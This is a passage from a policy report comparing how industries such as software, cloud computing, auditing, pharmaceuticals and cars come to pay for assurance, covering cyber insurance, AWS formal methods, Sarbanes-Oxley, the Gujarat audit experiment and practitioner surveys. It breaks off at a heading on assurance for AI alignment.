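Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) conclude in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* that the market for cyber insurance, which covers the costs of data breaches and other attacks, grew but did little to improve its customers' security. Insurers would seem to have a reason to demand better security, since the software users they insure bear most of the losses. In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security held a meeting on how to expand cyber insurance. Officials hoped insurers would learn from claims which precautions worked, then offer discounts to customers who took them.

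One reason was poor data. Companies did not have to report most attacks, and attackers changed their methods as defences improved. In 2019 and 2020 insurers failed to foresee a surge in claims for ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

Insurers also rarely examined a customer's systems in depth. They relied on questionnaires, in which a company could truthfully report that it used multi-factor authentication (an identity check in addition to a password) even if it had forgotten to turn this on for some old accounts. Most insurers set premiums by revenue and industry, so a company that spent an extra $1m on security paid the same premium as a careless rival of the same size.

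Insurers had particular trouble with catastrophes. Companies all over the world use the same few operating systems and cloud providers, so a single flaw could bring claims from a large share of an insurer's customers at once. Many insurers responded by limiting how much cover they sold and excluding some of the worst attacks. Trout's theory suggests that insurers could do the most good by covering rare disasters of this kind.

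Trout, who works for an insurance start-up, replies that cyber insurers have begun to solve the information problem. They now scan customers' systems continuously, partly with help from cloud providers, and have agreed on some controls to require, including multi-factor authentication. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* also credits insurers' caution with making such measures standard. Trout adds that even crude premiums rise as a company does more business, which discourages excessive risk. In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, Sharkey and Abraham call American cyber insurance a thriving business worth $16.5bn, although this figure reflects the risk that companies pass to insurers and doesn't show how much they have reduced it.

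Trout concedes that insurers have sometimes made security worse. After an attack, some provide lawyers who stop investigators from sharing their findings with the victim, because a written report could become evidence of negligence. The victim then doesn't learn how to prevent the next attack. Trout thinks only laws requiring disclosure can solve this.

The defenders have a good case on multi-factor authentication, but that precaution is unusually easy to check, like the safety devices in Shavell's analysis of insurance. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a cyber insurance market that took about 20 years to mature and still did not develop proper means of verification. Cyber insurers also deal mainly with companies that use software, while most flaws originate with the companies that write it.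 An insurer could charge a hospital more for running an insecure program, but the program's maker would notice only if the hospital switched.

### The exception: Amazon Web Services

Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power and storage to other companies, has used formal methods since 2011, although no regulator required it to. Its engineers usually check a system's design instead of proving its code correct. They write a short mathematical model of the system, often in a language called TLA+, and state what must always be true of it. A program called a model checker then tries every possible order of events in a small version of the system to find any that break a requirement.

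Suppose two servers are selling the last ticket to a concert. Each server reads the number of tickets left and then, if there is at least one, sells a ticket. These four steps can happen in six different orders:

- In two of them, one server finishes before the other starts, and only one ticket is sold.
- In the other four, both servers read the number before either makes a sale, so two people buy the same seat.

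Ordinary tests could easily miss this error if each server finishes in a fraction of a second. If three servers each take ten steps, those steps can happen in about 5.5 trillion orders, not counting crashes and lost messages.

*How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (2015) describes an early success with DynamoDB, a database that keeps copies of customers' data in several data centres. The engineer who designed its copying and recovery methods had already tested them extensively and written informal proofs. He then learned TLA+ and wrote a detailed specification in a couple of weeks. The model checker found a bug that could lose data, and the shortest sequence of events that triggered it had 35 steps. Design reviews, code reviews and tests had all missed it. By 2015 Amazon's engineers had used TLA+ on ten large systems, and beginners were getting useful results in two to three weeks.

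Many engineers still found TLA+ too mathematical, so since 2019 AWS has developed P, a language closer to the way its programmers already think. Brooker and Desai (2025), in *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, report that teams behind several of its main products use P. Engineers used it when they changed the S3 storage service so that customers always get the latest version of their data, and it helped them remove several design errors early. A tool from 2023 helps catch code that departs from the design by comparing records from running systems with the P model.

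AWS reserves full proof for code where a mistake would be especially dangerous. Its engineers have proved key properties of Firecracker, which separates customers' programs from the machines they run on. For Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what, they proved one version correct and tested the version customers use against it.

Unlike most software companies, Amazon pays for formal methods. Its engineers emphasise the danger of losing customers' data, which no later patch can restore. AWS also runs its software itself, so it bears costs that a seller of packaged software leaves to its customers. Its staff have to repair a failed service, and it credits customers' bills when a service is less reliable than promised. Amazon's engineers don't say that the cost of outages led them to adopt formal methods, but that cost gives the company a reason to keep paying for them.

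AWS also keeps the savings from modelling and proof because it runs its own software. Its engineers modelled a protocol for the Aurora database and found a way to complete a transaction in one and a half network round trips instead of two. Proof also let them use faster code for RSA, a common encryption method, raising throughput by up to 94% on one of Amazon's own processors. If a company sold this code for customers to run, the customers would get the savings on computing bills.

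All of this evidence comes from Amazon's employees, who give no figures for the total cost or the number of outages prevented. Formal methods also do little to predict self-reinforcing overloads. If a server slows down, the programs waiting for it may stop waiting and resend their requests, which adds to its work and slows it further, even though no program has a bug. Brooker and Desai count such failures among the most important causes of cloud outages, and AWS mostly studies them with simulations.

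In October 2025 two automated programs that maintained DynamoDB's network address interfered with each other and left the address blank for an entire region. Many companies' websites and apps went down for hours, and AWS's bill credits would have covered little of what they lost. A model checker can find this type of error, but the early specifications covered how DynamoDB copies and recovers data, and the fault was in the system that gives other programs its address.

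### The Cyber Resilience Act

Companies that sell software for others to run don't have Amazon's incentives, but the European Union is giving them legal ones. Its Cyber Resilience Act, which entered into force in December 2024, covers most software and connected devices on the EU market. The Act applies in stages:

- From 11 September 2026, manufacturers must report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours.
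- From 11 December 2027, they must also assess security risks, release products without known exploitable flaws, and provide security updates for as long as people are likely to use the product, normally at least five years.

Authorities can fine a manufacturer up to €15m or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and can order unsafe products off the market. A separate EU product liability directive covers compensation for people harmed by defective software.

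The Act does not require formal verification, and most manufacturers can assess their own products. Makers of operating systems can do so only if they follow approved European standards or certification schemes. Otherwise an outside body has to examine the product.

The Orange Book applied only to some government purchases, so a vendor could ignore it and sell to everyone else. The Cyber Resilience Act applies to all commercial sellers in the EU, which makes it harder for careless companies to undercut careful ones. Some sellers will no doubt respond mainly with paperwork, as vendors did for the NSA's evaluators. That will be harder with the duty to report and fix flaws after sale, because outside researchers and attackers keep finding flaws regardless of the paperwork.

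## Company accounts: audits paid for by the audited

Because software buyers can't see what they are getting, they seldom pay extra for assurance. Investors can't see inside a company's books either, but by 1933 about 80% of American public companies were paying outside accountants to check them, before federal law required it.

### Why companies bought audits voluntarily

Managers know more about a company's finances than the people who put money into it, and some of them lie. Investors allow for this by offering less for the company's shares, and lenders by charging more interest. Suppose a company wants to borrow $10m, and lenders would charge 7% without an audit and 6% with one. The audit saves the company $100,000 a year, so it is worth buying if it costs less than that. An unaudited company bears the cost of the higher interest and lower share price itself, whereas a software company's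 customers bear most of the cost of its bugs.

Watts and Zimmerman (1983), in *Agency Problems, Auditing, and the Theory of the Firm*, argued that audits arose in this way long before governments required them, with examples going back to English merchant guilds in the 11th century. George Benston reported in 1969 that 82% of a sample of companies on the New York Stock Exchange had auditors in 1926, and 94% in 1934.

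*Public Company Auditing Around the Securities Exchange Act* (Bourveau, Breuer and colleagues, 2021) gives the fullest figures, based on a computer search of old annual reports from 1,528 companies. The share of companies with an audit rose steadily from under 30% in 1900 to about 80% in 1933. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which soon required companies on stock exchanges to have their annual reports audited. Bourveau and colleagues estimate that this added at most eight percentage points to the share of companies audited.

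Companies also seem to have cared who audited them. They tended to hire auditors who had many other clients and specialised in their industry. An auditor with many clients has more to lose from a reputation for approving false accounts.

### What the early figures show

Bourveau and colleagues conclude that public company auditing is not a product of regulation. They also found that share prices and the ease of trading shares did not change significantly at companies that the law forced to buy audits, compared with companies that already had them.

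Defenders of regulation have several possible answers to this. The New York Stock Exchange had been asking newly listed companies to commit to annual audits since 1932, so some late adopters were already under pressure. The law also forced some large companies to buy audits, and a fraud at one of those could damage trust in the whole market. If the law made investors trust every company more, a comparison between companies would miss the benefit. Bourveau and colleagues think such a market-wide benefit is unlikely, because shares that traded outside the exchanges, where the law did not apply, followed similar trends.

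The figures are good evidence that companies will pay for audits without a law requiring them. They are much weaker evidence on whether anyone needs to supervise the auditors, because the SEC at first left both standards and supervision to the profession. They are also only counts of audits, and don't show how many false accounts the auditors caught.

Auditors were also promising less by then. In 1926 the lender Ultramares sued the accounting firm Touche, Niven for approving the false accounts of a company that then failed. The final ruling, in the early 1930s, exposed auditors to claims from outsiders for gross negligence as well as fraud. Auditors had often vouched for a company's financial position, but they now moved towards giving an opinion on whether its accounts followed accepted accounting rules. Leading firms promoted this change to limit what investors could expect of them.

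### Who chooses the auditor

An audit is meant to protect investors from managers, but for most of the 20th century managers effectively chose the auditor. An auditor who refused to approve the accounts could lose the client. Boeing employees faced a similar conflict when they certified the 737 MAX on the government's behalf.

In 1933 and 1934, lawmakers considered using government auditors. Leading accountants persuaded them that private firms had the expertise and independence to do the work, and that a federal service would be expensive. Wiesen (1978) also records the argument that managers cooperate better with an auditor they trust than with a government agent. The nuclear industry's inspectors defend their secrecy on similar grounds.

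Evidence from credit ratings casts doubt on whether reputation restrains auditors, even though one scandal could drive away all their other clients. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by investors and the other by the companies themselves. The agencies' ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

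### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron, an energy trader in Houston, was one of the largest companies in the United States by revenue in 2000. It kept debts and bad investments out of its accounts by moving them into partnerships, some run by its own finance chief. In November 2001 it cut its reported profits for the previous four years by nearly $600m, and in December it filed for bankruptcy.

Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned $52m from the company in 2000, including $27m for consulting and other non-audit work. In February 2001 Andersen's partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, noted that its fees could reach $100m a year, and decided to keep it. When an Andersen accounting expert objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen took him off the account.

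Andersen's worldwide revenue was about $9bn, and Enron supplied little more than half a percent of it. The firm as a whole therefore risked much more than it stood to gain by approving Enron's accounts. But the partner in charge of the audit had far more to lose from Enron's departure than the firm did. A large firm's reputation protects investors only if the firm can control the partners who deal with each client.

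Andersen's staff destroyed Enron documents as the SEC began to investigate, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. Andersen stopped auditing public companies that August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge had instructed the jury incorrectly, but by then the firm had lost its clients and nearly all its staff.

### What Congress changed

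In June 2002 WorldCom, a telephone company that Andersen also audited, admitted that it had wrongly accounted for $3.8bn of expenses. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act the next month. The Act's main changes were these:

- The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation, registers auditors, sets their standards, inspects their work and can punish them.
- An auditor can't sell most kinds of consulting to a company it audits.
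- A committee of independent directors, instead of the managers, hires the auditor and agrees the fee.
- The partner in charge of an audit must hand over to another partner after five years.
- The chief executive and finance chief must sign a statement that the accounts are accurate. If they knowingly sign a false one, they can go to prison.
- Under section 404, managers must assess the company's internal controls, and at larger companies the auditor must check them too.

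The audited company still pays the auditor. Three former heads of the SEC wanted companies to change audit firms regularly, but Congress did not require it. The independent committees may also have done less than their supporters hoped. Stock exchanges had introduced a similar rule in 1999, and *Did the 1999 NYSE and NASDAQ Listing Standard Changes on Audit Committee* (Kim and Klein, 2017) found no evidence that the rule raised companies' market value or the quality of their accounts.

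### Was section 404 worth the cost?

Internal controls are the procedures that keep errors and theft from distorting the accounts. For example, a company might bar the employee who approves a new supplier from also paying that supplier. Under section 404, someone has to document and test hundreds of such procedures.

An SEC survey in 2009 put the average yearly cost at $2.3m for companies whose auditors had to check their controls, down from $2.9m before regulators simplified the rules in 2007. This is a small expense for a multinational. Small companies pay less, but the bill takes a much larger share of their revenue because much of the work is the same at any size.

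The economist Peter Iliev measured the effect on small companies by comparing firms on either side of a $75m threshold. Those with less than that in publicly held shares could delay complying. Companies that had to comply reported earnings more cautiously, as Congress intended, but the requirement lowered their market value overall. Congress permanently exempted companies below the threshold from the auditor's check in 2010, and the SEC exempted more companies with low revenue in 2020.

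The exemption has costs of its own. Weili Ge, Allison Koester and Sarah McVay estimated that exempt companies saved $388m in audit fees between 2007 and 2014. But some had weak controls that they did not disclose, and failing to fix them reduced those companies' earnings by an estimated $719m. The $719m figure depends on a model of how many companies had hidden problems, so it is much less certain than the figure for audit fees.

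Researchers also disagree about whether investors reward good controls. Hollis Ashbaugh-Skaife and colleagues found that the return investors demanded changed by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points when a company's controls got better or worse. Maria Ogneva and colleagues found no difference in that return once they allowed for other company features. The case for section 404 is therefore reasonable for large companies and doubtful for the smallest.

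### The PCAOB in 2026

The PCAOB inspects the largest audit firms every year and examines some of their audits in detail. Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett found that share prices reacted more strongly to companies' earnings after these inspections began, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more.

Inspections work less well if auditors know which audits the inspectors will pick. KPMG, one of the four largest firms, hired people from the PCAOB and obtained its confidential lists of audits to be inspected. Some KPMG staff then improved the files for those audits before the inspectors arrived. KPMG paid a $50m penalty in 2019 for this and for cheating on training exams.

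Public companies and brokers fund the PCAOB through a compulsory fee, so an audit firm can't threaten to withhold payment. The board depends instead on the SEC, which appoints its members and must approve its standards and budget, as Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB unveils draft strategic plan for 2026-2030, seeks public feedback* explains. If an auditor appeals a punishment to the SEC, it is suspended until the SEC decides otherwise. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB and give its work to the SEC, but the Senate dropped the measure on procedural grounds.

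The board survived but is shrinking. Its budget was $399.7m in 2025, according to King & Spalding's *PCAOB Approves Budget Decrease for 2026* (2025), and $362.1m in 2026. The 2026 budget cut the chair's salary by 52% and planned for 47 fewer staff, according to PCAOB's *Statement in Support of the Board’s 2026 Budget*. The board has approved $350m for 2027, which the SEC has yet to confirm.

The PCAOB is also loosening some rules. It now proposes to drop a requirement, adopted in 2024, that the largest auditors hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls (Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In August 2026 it announced plans to close the office that represented investors (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). But it set up five specialist enforcement units in November.

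*PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the board will concentrate its enforcement on misconduct that has demonstrably cost investors money. This could save effort on minor rule breaches. But a careless audit may not cost anyone money for years, and inspections are meant to catch it before then.

### The Gujarat experiment

Sarbanes-Oxley changed many things at once for nearly every listed company, so it is hard to tell what would have happened without it. Duflo and colleagues ran a better test with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India, changing how auditors worked for a randomly chosen half of a group of factories.

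Since 1996, Gujarat's most polluting factories had needed a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the air and wastewater, and sent a report to the factory and the regulator. The factory chose the auditor and paid about $480 on average, although a proper audit of a typical factory would have cost about $800. Many auditors were evidently skipping some measurements.

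The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. In the control group, 240 factories went on hiring their own auditors. For the other 233, the researchers made four changes:

1. They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
2. They paid the auditor from a central fund, at a flat rate of about $900 in the first year.
3. They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The auditors knew the chance of a back-check, but nobody announced the visits.
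4. In the second year, they paid auditors according to accuracy.

The accuracy score for each pollutant was

(auditor's reading − back-check reading) ÷ standard deviation of back-check readings.

The researchers averaged the scores for water pollutants and air pollutants separately, then averaged the two results. A score of 0 meant that the auditor agreed with the back-checks, and a negative score meant that the auditor had reported too little pollution. Average pay was still $900 per audit, but the most accurate half of the auditors earned $1,050, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

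Near the end of the second year, the researchers also back-checked some factories in the control group without warning the auditors. Auditors reported that 7% of these factories exceeded the legal limit for dust from boiler chimneys, while the back-checks found that 59% did. Most of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where a false figure would attract little attention.

| | Factory hires the auditor | Reformed system |
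|---|---|---|
| Dust readings that auditors put at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings that back-checks put in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants that auditors put within the limit, minus the share that back-checks did | 29 points | 5 points |

The reforms cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some firms audited factories in both groups at the same time, so better auditors don't explain the drop. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when they worked under the new system.

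### Did the factories pollute less?

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the factories. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

The dirtiest factories made nearly all the reductions, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This matches how the regulator punished offenders. It threatened to close a factory or cut off its power in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Accurate reports therefore changed little for a factory slightly over the limit.

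The average also depends on a few control factories with extremely high readings. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the reduction shrank from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. They think the high readings were genuine, because those factories had long records of violations. They tentatively estimate that the reforms cost $1,300 per factory and brought benefits worth $7,300, but the benefit estimate depends on strong assumptions about the harm from pollution.

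### How far the results carry over

The experiment tested all the reforms together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Paying auditors for accuracy probably helped, because reported pollution in the reformed group jumped just when that pay began. The other reforms support one another. An auditor paid a higher fee could still invent readings if nobody checked the work. If factories still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would win auditors business, and back-checks would have to outweigh that incentive.

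Changing auditors regularly was not enough to keep them honest in Gujarat. The old rules barred an audit firm from working for the same factory more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who lied. This suggests that compulsory rotation may not solve the problem in company accounts either, though American auditors face much closer supervision than Gujarat's did.

Sarbanes-Oxley introduced something like Gujarat's back-checks through the PCAOB, but not random assignment or central payment. Both would be harder to arrange for company accounts. An auditor can measure a chimney's emissions in a day but may need months to learn a multinational's books, so Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year. Someone would also have to set the fee, and if it were too low, auditors would skimp on their work, as they did at first in Gujarat. Payment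 is an issue for AI audits too. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

Back-checks also need something that a second person can measure, such as emissions from a chimney, where two competent engineers should get similar results. Competent accountants can honestly disagree about what a 20-year energy contract is worth, and Enron booked expected profits from such contracts years before it received the money. A bonus for matching the second accountant's answer might only teach auditors to give conventional answers. For such valuations, an inspector can check whether the auditor looked at the evidence and challenged the managers' assumptions, but may not be able to tell whether the final number was right.

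## What the industries have in common and where they differ

The table compares the industries on the features most likely to explain how much assurance a company buys. AWS has its own row because, unlike most software companies, Amazon runs the software it writes.

| Industry | Who bears the loss | Who can stop the sale | Can the maker fix a fault later? | Is failure visible and traceable? | Accepted standard | What started it |
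|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microprocessors | Mostly the maker | No outside body | Rarely, for arithmetic | Yes, any owner could repeat the Pentium error | Yes, for arithmetic | Research, then the 1994 recall |
| Aircraft | Passengers, airlines, maker | FAA or EASA | Yes, but a grounding is very expensive | Yes, after a public investigation | DO-178C | Airlines' need for public trust, then crashes |
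| Driverless metros | Passengers, operator | Government, and the operator as buyer | Yes, with disruption | Yes | EN 50128, from 2001 | Errors found in an earlier system |
| Nuclear power | All reactor owners, and the public | NRC | The plant, but not the contamination | A meltdown is, bad habits aren't | NRC rules, INPO grades | Three Mile Island |
| Secure operating systems | The military | Purchasing offices, which often waived the rules | The program, but not the leaked secrets | Often not, since spies hide | Orange Book | Cost of separate computers |
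| Packaged software | Mostly customers and strangers | Nobody, until the new EU law | Yes, overnight | Crashes are, break-ins often aren't | None that most buyers demand | Little adoption |
| AWS | AWS and its customers | No outside body | The service, but not lost data | Yes | None | Design errors that tests missed |
| Company accounts | Investors, who charge the company for the risk | SEC and stock exchanges | The accounts, but not the lost money | Often not for years | Accounting and auditing rules | Need for outside money, then Enron |

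### Whose loss it is

Companies tend to buy more assurance when they bear more of the losses from faults in their products. Intel would have to replace faulty chips, and AWS has to repair its own service. Customers bear most of the losses from faults in packaged software, and its sellers buy little assurance.

A British bank's electronic cash card, Mondex, also fits this pattern. The card moved money directly to other cards with no bank involved, so anyone who broke its security could in effect print money. Woodcock and colleagues report that in the early 1990s the bank's development team chose one of the highest security grades then available, which required formal proof.

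It matters whether the person deciding on assurance bears the loss from a failure, as well as whether the organisation does. The military would have suffered from leaked secrets, but its purchasing offices kept buying weaker systems. One likely reason is that an office paid for a secure computer out of its own budget, while the damage from a leak would fall on the armed forces as a whole, perhaps years later. Arthur Andersen had the same problem with the partner who audited Enron.

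### Disasters

Only some of the assurance in the table followed a disaster. The nuclear industry created INPO after Three Mile Island, and Congress created a supervisor for auditors after Enron. But the Paris metro, AWS and the first companies to buy audits all paid for assurance without a disaster of their own.

Inmos, a British chip maker, began designing a new processor in 1986. Its engineers turned to formal methods when they saw that testing the floating-point unit would take months. They continued the conventional effort in parallel, and the formal one finished at least three months sooner. Inmos estimated that delay cost $1m a month.

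The link with disasters is stronger for rules that bind a whole industry. A single company can act on its own estimate of the risk, but a legislature has to overcome the objections of companies that don't want to pay, and those objections carry less weight after people have died. Aviation is an exception, because leaders of the young American airline industry asked for the federal safety rules that Congress passed in 1926. They thought the business could not grow until the public trusted it.

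### Evidence that earns credit

A company that needs a certificate pays for the evidence that the certifier accepts. Most avionics developers kept testing because the rules gave them credit for tests, and computer makers that needed a C2 rating sought it for their existing products.

Intel and AWS don't fit this pattern, because no authority gave them credit for their proofs. They used the evidence themselves, to find errors or replace tests. Surveys suggest this is common among users of formal methods. In Woodcock and colleagues' sample of industrial projects, only 34% of responses named a certification standard that applied. Gleirscher and Marmsoler (2018), in *Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering*, asked 216 users and potential users what motivated them. The main motive was personal interest, and regulators played a minor part.

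That finding is weak evidence about assurance in general. Gleirscher and Marmsoler recruited volunteers through online groups and personal contacts, estimated a response rate of 1–2%, and found that 72% of respondents had used formal methods in academic work. An engineer's reason for liking proof may also differ from an employer's reason for paying for it. And regulators mostly require tests and documents, which a survey about formal methods would not cover.

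### When reputation matters

Intel's reputation suffered because any owner could reproduce the error and knew Intel had made the chip. Enron's auditor kept its reputation for years because outsiders couldn't tell that the accounts were false.

Even a highly visible failure may not drive customers away if they can't easily switch. CrowdStrike's update crashed millions of computers in 2024, and this was widely known within hours, but the company reported that it kept about 97% of its subscription revenue in the following months. Large customers can't easily replace security software that runs on every machine they own. IBM, by contrast, was about to start selling a rival processor when it stopped shipping Pentium computers.

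The public doesn't need to see the failure either. INPO's grades are secret, but they embarrass chief executives in front of one another.

### Methods that don't exist yet

Pressure can make companies use a method sooner, but it can't guarantee that one exists. Intel could respond to the recall with proof only because the research was already under way, and the Orange Book had to leave proof of program code for the future.

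The Paris metro operator is a partial exception. It helped pay for its own tool, but it started with a working prototype and a problem that engineers could specify precisely. *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (Brugger, Denis and Müller, 2025) analyses 29 of 30 interviews with people who prove programs correct. Eleven interviewees said that proof is feasible only when the requirements are well defined, or is of limited use when they aren't.

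An assurance method gets cheaper with use, as Intel found. Woodcock and colleagues describe experiments at Rockwell Collins, an avionics maker, in which repeated use on similar problems cut the cost by up to a factor of ten.

### A first test: prescription drugs

None of these patterns were drawn from the drug industry, so it is a fair test of them. Patients bear most of the harm from a bad drug and can rarely judge drugs for themselves. If the patterns hold, drug companies should have done little testing until the law required it, and then done the kind of testing required.

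In 1937 a Tennessee company sold a liquid form of a new antibacterial drug without testing its safety. The solvent was a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze, and over 100 people died, many of them children. Selling an untested drug was legal, so the company was fined only for calling the product an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol. It paid about $26,000. A stronger drug law, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) says had been stuck in Congress for five years, passed in 1938.

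For the first time, companies had to show that a drug was safe before selling it, although approval was automatic if the FDA did not act in time. Congress did not require them to show that a drug worked until 1962, after thalidomide, a sedative that the FDA had never approved, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies abroad. By then, companies had filed 13,000 applications for new drugs, according to *Part III*, a chapter of the FDA's official history.

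The 1962 law also applied to drugs already on sale, so we can see what companies had done when they had to show only that their drugs were safe. *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* describes how 180 specialists in 30 panels helped the FDA review more than 3,400 of these drugs, which lasted into the early 1980s. Companies had paid for the evidence they needed to sell these drugs, but the FDA judged about 30% of them ineffective.

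Companies now pay heavily for evidence that drugs work. Thomas Moore and colleagues estimated in 2018 that the median cost of a trial supporting a drug's approval in 2015 or 2016 was $19m. Most drugs need more than one such trial, and companies also pay for trials of drugs that fail. By contrast, American law lets companies sell dietary supplements without first showing that they work. Few supplement makers run large trials, although their customers also swallow the product and can't judge whether it works.

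The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 law had done more harm than good. The number of new drugs had fallen by more than half, and he found little sign that the remaining ones were better. Defenders can reply that many of the missing drugs would have been useless, and that companies may already have been running out of easy discoveries. Both sides agree that the law changed what companies spent, but they disagree about whether the assurance was worth it.

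The drug industry also shows how much assurance depends on what the regulator accepts as evidence. In 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab for Alzheimer's disease because it cleared protein deposits from the brain, although the two main trials had conflicting results on whether it slowed patients' decline. *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* argues that this case and three others cast doubt on whether the FDA will act on new evidence about approved drugs.

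The patterns hold fairly well under this test. The drug industry also fits the pattern about missing methods, because researchers had worked out how to run randomised trials in the 1940s, before Congress required proof that drugs worked.

### A second test: cars

Since the 1960s, American carmakers have certified for themselves that new models meet federal crash safety standards, without needing the government's approval. The regulator tests some cars after they go on sale and can order a recall, and injured people can sue. Judging by the patterns, this approach should work best for faults that investigators can easily trace.

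In 2014 General Motors recalled 2.6m cars with ignition switches that could slip out of position while the car was moving, which turned off the engine and disabled the airbags. The company's compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths. Some of its engineers had known for about a decade that the switches slipped, but treated this as an inconvenience because they didn't realise it affected the airbags. The accidents looked like ordinary crashes to police.

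A lawsuit helped to expose the fault when an engineer working for one victim's family took some switches apart and found that General Motors had changed the design without changing the part number. Liability produced this evidence only after years in which the company had faced almost no pressure to look for the cause.

Carmakers do need approval for exhaust emissions, and this gave Volkswagen a reason to cheat. Software in its diesel cars recognised the laboratory test and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. The authorities relied on results that Volkswagen supplied, and most of the harm fell on strangers who breathed the air. Researchers found the discrepancy by driving the cars with measuring equipment on board, much as Gujarat's engineers checked the auditors' readings.

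Carmakers took up ISO 26262, an international standard for the safety of car electronics, though neither a licence nor a disaster forced them to. It was first published in 2011, as cars were coming to depend on software. Engineers using it grade each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and whether the driver could avoid the harm. American law doesn't require the standard, but carmakers write it into contracts with their suppliers. They have good reason to, since they usually have to organise the recall when a supplier's part fails. When faulty airbags bankrupted the supplier Takata in 2017, carmakers had to pay much of the cost of replacing them.

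ISO 26262 recommends formal verification for its two highest grades, but less strongly than the railway standard does. Carmakers mostly rely on tests, as aircraft makers do.

The car industry therefore fits the patterns about traceable failure and credited evidence. But it weakens the claim that companies adopt a demanding standard only when a licensing authority requires it, because a large buyer that bears the cost of failure can require one too.

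### What practitioners report

Surveys cover more companies than these cases do, though most ask only about formal methods. Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol, in *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods*, invited 170 specialists and received 130 replies. Asked whether the methods were profitable enough to outweigh their costs, the experts answered:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Immediately profitable | 15.4% |
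| Profitable in the medium and long term | 58.5% |
| Profitable in the long term only | 12.3% |
| No return | 2.3% |
| No opinion | 11.5% |

If these experts are right, many companies are passing up a profitable investment. The survey also asked why more companies don't use the methods, and experts could choose several reasons. The most common was engineers' lack of training, chosen by 71.5%. Many companies give too little attention to quality and security, according to 56.2%, and 46.9% blamed a poor fit with certification. Only 26.9% chose high cost with no immediate benefit. One expert raised the problem of who bears the loss, complaining that "companies get away with the consequences of their bad development".

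But these people have built careers on formal methods, and they may blame training too readily. Companies would train more engineers if they expected to profit from it. Brugger and colleagues heard more about cost, even though most of their interviewees were academics and over half had helped develop the tools they used. Ten of the 29 raised the balance of costs and benefits as a barrier, and one called proof "ridiculously expensive". Twenty-two said that whether proof is worthwhile depends partly on how critical the software is.

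Project data favour formal methods more on time than on money. In Woodcock and colleagues' survey, formal methods reportedly saved time on 30% of projects and added time on 10%, while respondents could not say for the rest. The share of projects using model checking, which is largely automatic, rose from 14% in the 1990s to 59% in the 2000s, while the use of proof did not rise. Companies seem readier to adopt a method when it needs less work from specialists.

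*Reality Check on Formal Methods in Industry* (Chiari, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with seven practitioners whose companies use a commercial tool of this automatic kind. The practitioners said the tool improved their software with little disruption to their work. One author works for the tool's maker, and the sample included no companies that had tried the tool and given it up.

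Developers also do much ordinary checking without certification. In *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025), only 24% of 41 respondents said their system had gone through certification. But 78% of the 36 who answered a later question had checked that their software was correct, and 83% had checked its performance. The survey doesn't show how thorough those checks were.

### How much the comparison can prove

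The cases are a biased sample. The Pentium bug and Three Mile Island are famous because they had large consequences, while near misses that changed nothing leave little for historians to find. The project surveys are selective too. Woodcock and colleagues chose projects they already knew had used formal methods, and *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) covers only verified systems that had been put into use. Neither survey can show how often companies considered proof and decided against it.

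The pressures also tend to occur together. After Three Mile Island, reactor owners faced stricter regulators, a frightened public and demands from their own insurer, all within a few years. With eight rows and several possible causes, more than one explanation will fit the table.

Better comparisons are rare. Inmos ran two development efforts side by side, but only for one component at one company. Economists could compare reactors that changed owners with reactors that did not, but the owners had chosen which ones to sell. The Gujarat experiment assigned factories at random, which makes it the best evidence here on how to get honest audits. It can't show what makes a company willing to buy an audit, because the law already required the audits and the researchers paid for the reformed audits.

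## What assurance of alignment AI labs can buy, and what they buy now

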